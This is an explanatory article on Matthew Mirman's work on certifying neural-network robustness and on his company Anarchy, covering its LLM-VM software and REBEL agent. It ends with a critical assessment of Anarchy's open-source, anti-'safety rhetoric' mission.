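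A single box or zonotope does not work here because it is convex. If it contains the first and last pictures, it also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a double exposure of two heads. The researchers therefore followed the line itself through both networks. A linear layer keeps a straight line straight, and a ReLU bends it wherever a neuron's input crosses zero, so the line becomes a chain of segments. Tracking every segment is exact but can exhaust the computer's memory. To save memory, their verifier, ApproxLine, replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes and keeps the long segments exact.

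Each segment also has a weight, its share of the original line, which allows proofs about proportions. In the paper's small example, a ReLU turns a chain of four segments into six. The verifier puts five of them, with a total weight of 0.6, into one box. If the whole box ends up in the right class, the classifier is correct on at least 60% of the line.

The researchers tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using a decoder and a detector of 40 facial attributes, with almost 100,000 neurons in total. For 100 pairs of photographs, ApproxLine determined the proportion of correct answers to within 0.002 on average, in under 30 seconds. The researchers proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed correct at every angle as one head turned. They proved the same for 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young", when a moustache was added to one face. The "no beard" detector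 was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

These bounds are tight, but each covers only one line between two codes. They also depend on the autoencoder, so if it draws a turning head badly, the proof applies to the bad drawings. The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), renamed the verifier GenProve and listed age and hair colour among the changes that generative models can produce. Others have since built on the approach. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) treats many kinds of image change as directions in the space of codes.

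Mirman also contributed to *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019), which used DiffAI to train agents for five Atari games. On average, the agents provably chose the same action even if every pixel changed by one brightness level out of 255. Their scores barely changed in Freeway (33.0 to 32.5) but fell from 20.2 to 5.1 in Pong and by almost half in Road Runner.

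### Certified training in 2026

Researchers now seldom train with Box bounds alone. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, as of June 2026, is 65.08%, from a method called AD-CERT in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It starts with a teacher, a network trained against attacks, which is accurate and hard to fool but practically impossible to certify. A second network of the same design, the student, then minimises

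(1 − α) · (difference from the teacher) + α · (Box loss).

The first term compares the student's output on an attacked image with the teacher's output on the clean one. The second is the cross-entropy of the worst-case scores, as in the DeepMind method. After training, a more precise prover certifies the student. It starts from linear bounds and splits the problem into cases if the bounds are too loose.

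AD-CERT and the 2025 monograph by Gagandeep Singh and others keep only one idea from differentiable abstract interpretation, which is to use proven bounds to guide training.

A few months earlier, De Palma (2026) had introduced a similar method, CC-Dist, in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. In CC-Dist, the student is trained to match the teacher's internal activations instead of its final outputs. The table compares the two methods with tuned Box training and with SortNet, a different type of network. "Accuracy" is measured on unchanged images.

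| Method | Accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box training alone | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

Ordinary networks reach 95% accuracy. The best certified accuracy is about 30 percentage points lower at the smaller ε and 55 points lower at the larger one. SortNet's 40.39% may no longer be the record for its type, since De Palma notes that such networks benefit from extra, artificially generated training images.

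At 8/255, progress on ReLU networks has been very slow. DeepMind's 32% dates from 2018, and most of the improvement since then has come from carefully tuning plain Box training. AD-CERT adds only about half a percentage point, roughly the uncertainty that De Palma reports for an average over six training runs. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that retrained the main methods under equal conditions, found that much of the claimed advantage of newer methods disappeared once the older ones were properly tuned.

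### A limit of the bounds or of the training?

Box bounds themselves may be the problem. At 8/255, the AD-CERT student's accuracy on unchanged images is 20 percentage points lower than its teacher's, although the two have the same design. To keep the Box loss low, the student apparently has to give up distinctions that the teacher can make. SortNet does not use Box bounds. Its layers never enlarge the largest change to any input value, so a large enough lead for the winning class proves that no allowed change to the image can alter the prediction. Because networks of this type do better at 8/255, De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have "fundamental limitations" there.

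The other reading is that good networks exist and training fails to find them. The existence theorem supports this, with the caveat about size, and so does the odd fact that tighter bounds usually produce worse networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, following earlier work, explains that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to optimise. The results at 2/255 are better evidence, because changing the rest of the loss while keeping the same Box bounds raised certified accuracy from 56% to 65%, so the bounds cannot have been what held it at 56%.

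For small changes, then, training was clearly a large part of the problem. Whether the same is true at 8/255 is an open question, but a perfect prover would add less than one percentage point there, because the AD-CERT student keeps 36.69% accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks and the prover already certifies 35.84%. Even the teacher, trained without a Box loss, keeps only 42% under attack. Most of the gap to 95% therefore comes from the difficulty of making a network of this size robust at all, even without a proof.

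Precise provers now run on much larger networks. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, including last author Gagandeep Singh, ran DeepPoly on an image network with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any earlier DeepPoly program in their comparison finished analyzing had about 968,000. Size is no longer the barrier it was for AI2, though a completed analysis may not prove anything useful.

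None of this work has produced a comparable guarantee for a large language model. These models are far larger still, and their input is text. Changing a word is not a small change to a number, so a ball of radius ε doesn't describe what users or attackers can do. The property to prove is also harder to state. A simple inequality between scores can express that a picture keeps its class, but there is no such formula for a model never giving dangerous advice.

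## Anarchy: its software, its later products and its stance on AI safety

Mirman's company built products on language models and did not try to certify the models. It started in May 2022 as Extensional, Inc., "with the goal of building AGI from code search", according to the history Anarchy published on GitHub. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The company renamed itself Anarchy in December 2022 and opened a hosting service at chat.dev in February 2023.

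Y Combinator accepted the company into its Winter 2023 batch. Mirman's co-founder, James Spoor, had worked at DeepCode, with which Mirman's supervisor Vechev was affiliated. In their launch post, the founders offered to connect customers' own software to language models. A developer would supply a description of an API (an interface through which one program calls another) and get back a chatbot that could answer questions by calling that API. The founders described getting consistent behaviour out of a language model as "black magic requiring constant vigilance" and warned against relying on a single provider.

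### LLM-VM

Anarchy's main product was LLM-VM, which it released for free under the MIT licence, allowing anyone to use, change or sell the code. It sat between a developer's program and a language model. The project's documentation, *LLM-VM*, compares the whole system to a computer in which the model is the processor, the prompt is the code, and external tools handle input and output.

The company also called LLM-VM a "JIT for natural language". A JIT, or just-in-time, compiler translates a program while it runs and can focus its optimization on the parts that run most often. Mirman had worked on one at Apple. The closest counterpart in LLM-VM was distillation. If a developer kept sending the same kind of task to a large model, the software would use that model to train a small one that could do the task more cheaply. One example in the documentation uses a model with 20 billion parameters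 to train one with 125 million. Anarchy promised to do this "without losing accuracy" but gave no measurements with that claim.

Developers needed three lines of Python to get an answer from a model. They could choose among seven options, including ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2, and run the open models on their own machines. The default versions were small even for 2023, with 350 million parameters for OPT and 1.3 billion for GPT-Neo.

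About half of the advertised features were only plans. The documentation describes tool use, faster inference, distillation, a Python library and a web server as available. It marks five other features as "roadmap":

- updating models or their sources from live data
- a playground in the browser
- load-balancing between models and providers
- output in fixed formats
- memory of earlier conversations

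Yet the introduction to the same document lists all five among the things LLM-VM does. The launch post had also advertised load-balancing, though possibly for the hosted service and not the free software.

A notice at the top of the documentation now reads "DEVELOPMENT ON PAUSE". It is undated, but MeshKore (2026), a directory of AI software, gives the project's last activity as 14 May 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *anarchy-ai / LLM-VM*, an entry in a database of open-source projects, counted 488 stars (users' bookmarks) and 142 forks (copies for further development), so programmers had taken some interest. It also counted 128 open issues, though the company had offered to pay programmers for fixing certain issues.

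### REBEL

LLM-VM used tools through two agents, FLAT and REBEL. *LLM Guided Inductive Inference for Solving Compositional Problems* (Sodani, Moos and Mirman, 2023) describes how REBEL, short for "recursion based extensible LLM", works. Mirman was the paper's last author, after Abhigya Sodani, a research intern at Anarchy, and Lauren Moos, who worked at another company, Yoyodyne.

Language models of the time could often recall two facts but fail to combine them. Take the question "What is the symbol of the currency used in the country where Haruki Murakami was born?" REBEL would handle it like this:

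1. The language model receives the question, a numbered list of tools and four examples of how to split questions. It writes subquestions in an order that lets earlier answers help with later ones, here "Where was Murakami born?" and "What is the currency of that country?"
2. REBEL applies the whole procedure to each subquestion, which may split again. To avoid going round in circles, it converts the questions into vectors and deletes any subquestion that is almost identical to its parent (a cosine similarity above 0.98).
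3. Each answer goes into a shared list of facts. After "Japan" and "yen", REBEL asks the model whether it can now answer the original question from the list or from its own knowledge. If it can, it answers "¥".
4. If it cannot, the model picks a tool by number and fills in the variable parts of the request, such as the search terms. REBEL adds the fixed parts, such as the web address and the access key.
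5. The model reads up to 15,000 characters of whatever comes back and answers from that.

This design made new tools easy to add, since each needed only a description in ordinary language and the technical details of its API. Nobody had to write code to interpret the tool's output. But Sodani and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes failed to find the answer in large amounts of unstructured text.

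They tested REBEL on GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) against ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches. They limited REBEL to a search tool because ReAct had no other. The main test was Compositional Celebrities, a collection of questions that each require combining two facts. The researchers used five of its 17 categories and 100 questions from each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

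| Category | ReAct | GPT-3 alone | REBEL without tools | REBEL with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded latitude of birthplace | 28 | 16 | 39 | 59 |
| Currency of birthplace | 85 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Currency symbol of birthplace | 35 | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Nobel literature laureate in year of birth | 33 | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| US president at date of birth | 53 | 44 | 91 | 90 |
| Average | 46.8 | 55.6 | 71.8 | 74.4 |

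REBEL beat ReAct by 27.6 percentage points, but ReAct was a weak baseline here, since plain GPT-3 also beat it. Compared with plain GPT-3, splitting questions raised the average by 16.2 points, and the search tool added only a further 2.6. That further gain came from the latitude questions, as search made results slightly worse across the other four categories combined.

This fits poorly with the paper's stated purpose, which was to answer questions that need knowledge from outside the model. GPT-3 could already supply most of the facts these questions required, but it often couldn't do the final processing, such as rounding a latitude, in one step. REBEL gave it extra steps for that.

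On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which each draw on several Wikipedia articles, REBEL scored 50% and ReAct 63%. REBEL broke the longer questions into huge trees of subquestions that drifted away from the original. On 100 factual claims from FEVER, REBEL judged 78% correctly, ReAct 72% and plain GPT-3 77%. With so few claims, these differences could easily be due to chance. The test also put ReAct at a disadvantage, because the researchers had removed every claim for which "not enough information" was the right verdict, so ReAct was marked wrong whenever it reported that it could not decide.

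REBEL was also slow, taking 9.8 seconds per celebrity question against 0.9 for GPT-3 alone, and every subquestion cost money. Sodani and colleagues warn that without tools one invented answer can "pollute the entire tree of reasoning". REBEL does not limit how far such an error spreads, whereas abstract interpretation is designed to track the worst case at each layer of a neural network.

The paper is now of historical interest because developers have since trained the models themselves to plan and use tools, and agents built on these models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

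### TruthSuite and DataSuite

Y Combinator's directory later lists the company under two other names, on undated pages. As TruthSuite, it offers fact checking for lawyers, who can use it to find consistent versions of events and false statements in testimony. The other page, *DataSuite*, describes a tool for collecting very large sets of media files and training generative models on them. Both pages carry Anarchy's launch post and the founding year 2022, so they must describe the same company.

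The TruthSuite page lists Mirman alone as an active founder, while the DataSuite page lists him and Spoor as former founders. The DataSuite page nonetheless describes the company as "active", with a team of four.

TruthSuite was probably the earlier name. Y Combinator's *Jobs at DataSuite* still gives truthsuite.com as the company's website, which would make sense if the company changed its name but kept its old address. Founders also usually go from active to former, not the reverse. However, the founders' answers on the TruthSuite page suggest the opposite order, because they are about managing datasets for training, which is what DataSuite does. Those answers may be left over from the Anarchy period.

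If this order is right, Mirman is probably no longer running the company. Neither page gives a later job.

### The mission statement

Anarchy's GitHub page opens with the company's mission to "democratize AI at whatever the cost". The company complains there of "AI safety rhetoric meaning locked-down APIs with inconsistent support" and promises to move towards open source, to speed up the commoditisation of AI, and not to judge what customers do with it as long as it is legal.

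The statement is unsigned and uses "we" for the company. A fuller copy of the page lists Mirman as chief executive. The tone is partly joking: LLM-VM's tagline was "irresponsible innovation", and on the page the company tells readers to "enjoy the singularity". Holding the company to every word would be unfair, but the complaint and the promises are specific enough to examine.

Anarchy complains that companies which talk about safety end up offering their models only over the internet and on their own terms. Customers cannot inspect such a model or keep using it after the provider withdraws it. Anarchy's own REBEL experiments used text-davinci-003 through OpenAI's API. OpenAI retired that model in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer repeat the experiments exactly.

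However, keeping a model behind an API can improve safety, because the provider can watch for misuse, block a customer and correct a faulty model. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and users can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, the AI governance researcher discussed when the costs of releasing the most advanced models might outweigh the benefits. One analogy in the interview was "open sourcing nuclear designs".

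Seger also discussed how open weights help safety research, and Mirman's doctoral work is a good example. AI2, DeepZ and DiffAI all calculate with a network's weights. An outsider who has only an API can attack a model and may find a failure, but cannot use these methods to prove that there is none. This is a strong argument for giving researchers the weights, but a weaker one for giving them to everybody, because a company could let selected auditors see them. "Inconsistent support" is a customer's complaint about service and has little to do with safety.

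**AI as a commodity.** In a commodity market, buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's, and suppliers compete mainly on price. LLM-VM moved AI slightly in that direction by letting developers switch models with a one-word change to their code. The founders hoped that every developer would eventually build AI systems for particular problems. In their example, a person with a rare cancer would adapt a shared "cancer-research-bot" to their own case.

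"Democratize" can refer to who gets to use a technology or to who gets to decide about it. Another interview with Seger, on the podcast AXRP (2023), covered what the word should mean for AI. Cheap and widely available models let more people use AI. But a company that pursues this "at whatever the cost" is deciding alone about risks that other people will bear. Price competition also leaves suppliers with less money and time for testing.

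A defender of Anarchy could answer that the large laboratories don't put their decisions to a vote either. If many companies can supply AI, none can dictate terms, and customers can leave a supplier whose models are unreliable. This is a convincing argument against concentrated power, but it doesn't address harm to third parties, because customers have little reason to pay extra for the safety of strangers.

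**No judgement of legal uses.** There is some case for letting the law decide which uses are acceptable. Legislatures make laws in public and courts interpret them, whereas a provider writes its own usage policy and can change it overnight. Developers also usually know more about their project than a provider does.

But law often lags behind technology, so a harmful new use may be legal for years. The condition is also hard to enforce, because Anarchy cannot see what customers do when LLM-VM runs a model on their own computers, and the MIT licence doesn't forbid any particular use.

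The usual reply is that toolmakers are not responsible for everything people do with their tools. Nobody expects the author of a compiler to vet the programs it compiles, and fraud is a crime whatever software the fraudster used. Society can also put safeguards elsewhere. For instance, banks can look for fraud, and DNA synthesis labs can screen orders. *The Open Source AI Question*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Robert Wright and Nathan Labenz, presents "defense in depth", or many layers of safety measures, as perhaps the best hope in a world of open-source AI.

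That reply is good enough for LLM-VM itself. The software mostly passed requests to models that others had made, the models it ran locally by default were weak, and customers who chose ChatGPT still had to follow OpenAI's rules. The reply is much less reassuring for a model that could help one person do enormous damage, because punishment would come too late. Defence in depth does not support Anarchy's promise in that case either, because a supplier that checks how people use its model is one of the layers of defence.

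### Mirman's own views

Mirman also had a podcast, Accelerometer, about AGI and doom, the possibility that AI destroys humanity. The subject does not indicate which side he took.

Mirman is listed as an author of one cautious paper about language models from the same period, *Ten simple rules for using large language models in science, version 1.0* (Smith, Bello and colleagues, 2024). It advises scientists to outline the risks before using a model, to keep confidential data out of it and to have an expert check everything it produces. It shows why with a question about nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil. ChatGPT cited a real study, but gave a number of worms less than a tenth of the study's estimate and reversed its finding about where they are most common.

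It is unclear how much of this came from Mirman. The article lists its 20 authors alphabetically, except for the first and last, so Mirman's eleventh place doesn't show how much he contributed. The article describes its authors as environmental scientists writing as users of language models, "not as AI developers", which fits Mirman poorly, as he headed Anarchy. Still, its advice is compatible with the company's promise not to judge legal uses, since both let users decide whether a use is acceptable. Its rule about confidential data also favours running models locally, as LLM-VM allowed.

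Mirman's ETH Zurich page lists "AI Safety" alongside "AI Security" and "AI Trustworthiness". The list dates from before the company, when Mirman was looking for a job and expected to graduate in early 2022. In the doctoral papers, safety is a property of a network that someone can try to prove, whereas in Anarchy's statement it is a reason that companies give for restricting access. A person can consistently want more provable safety and object to safety as a reason for restricting access. A certification researcher has a particular reason to hold both views, because certification needs open weights.

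The phrase "at whatever the cost" is harder to reconcile with the research. Certified training gives up a good deal of accuracy for a guarantee. In its statement, Anarchy does not ask for any evidence that a model is safe before its release.
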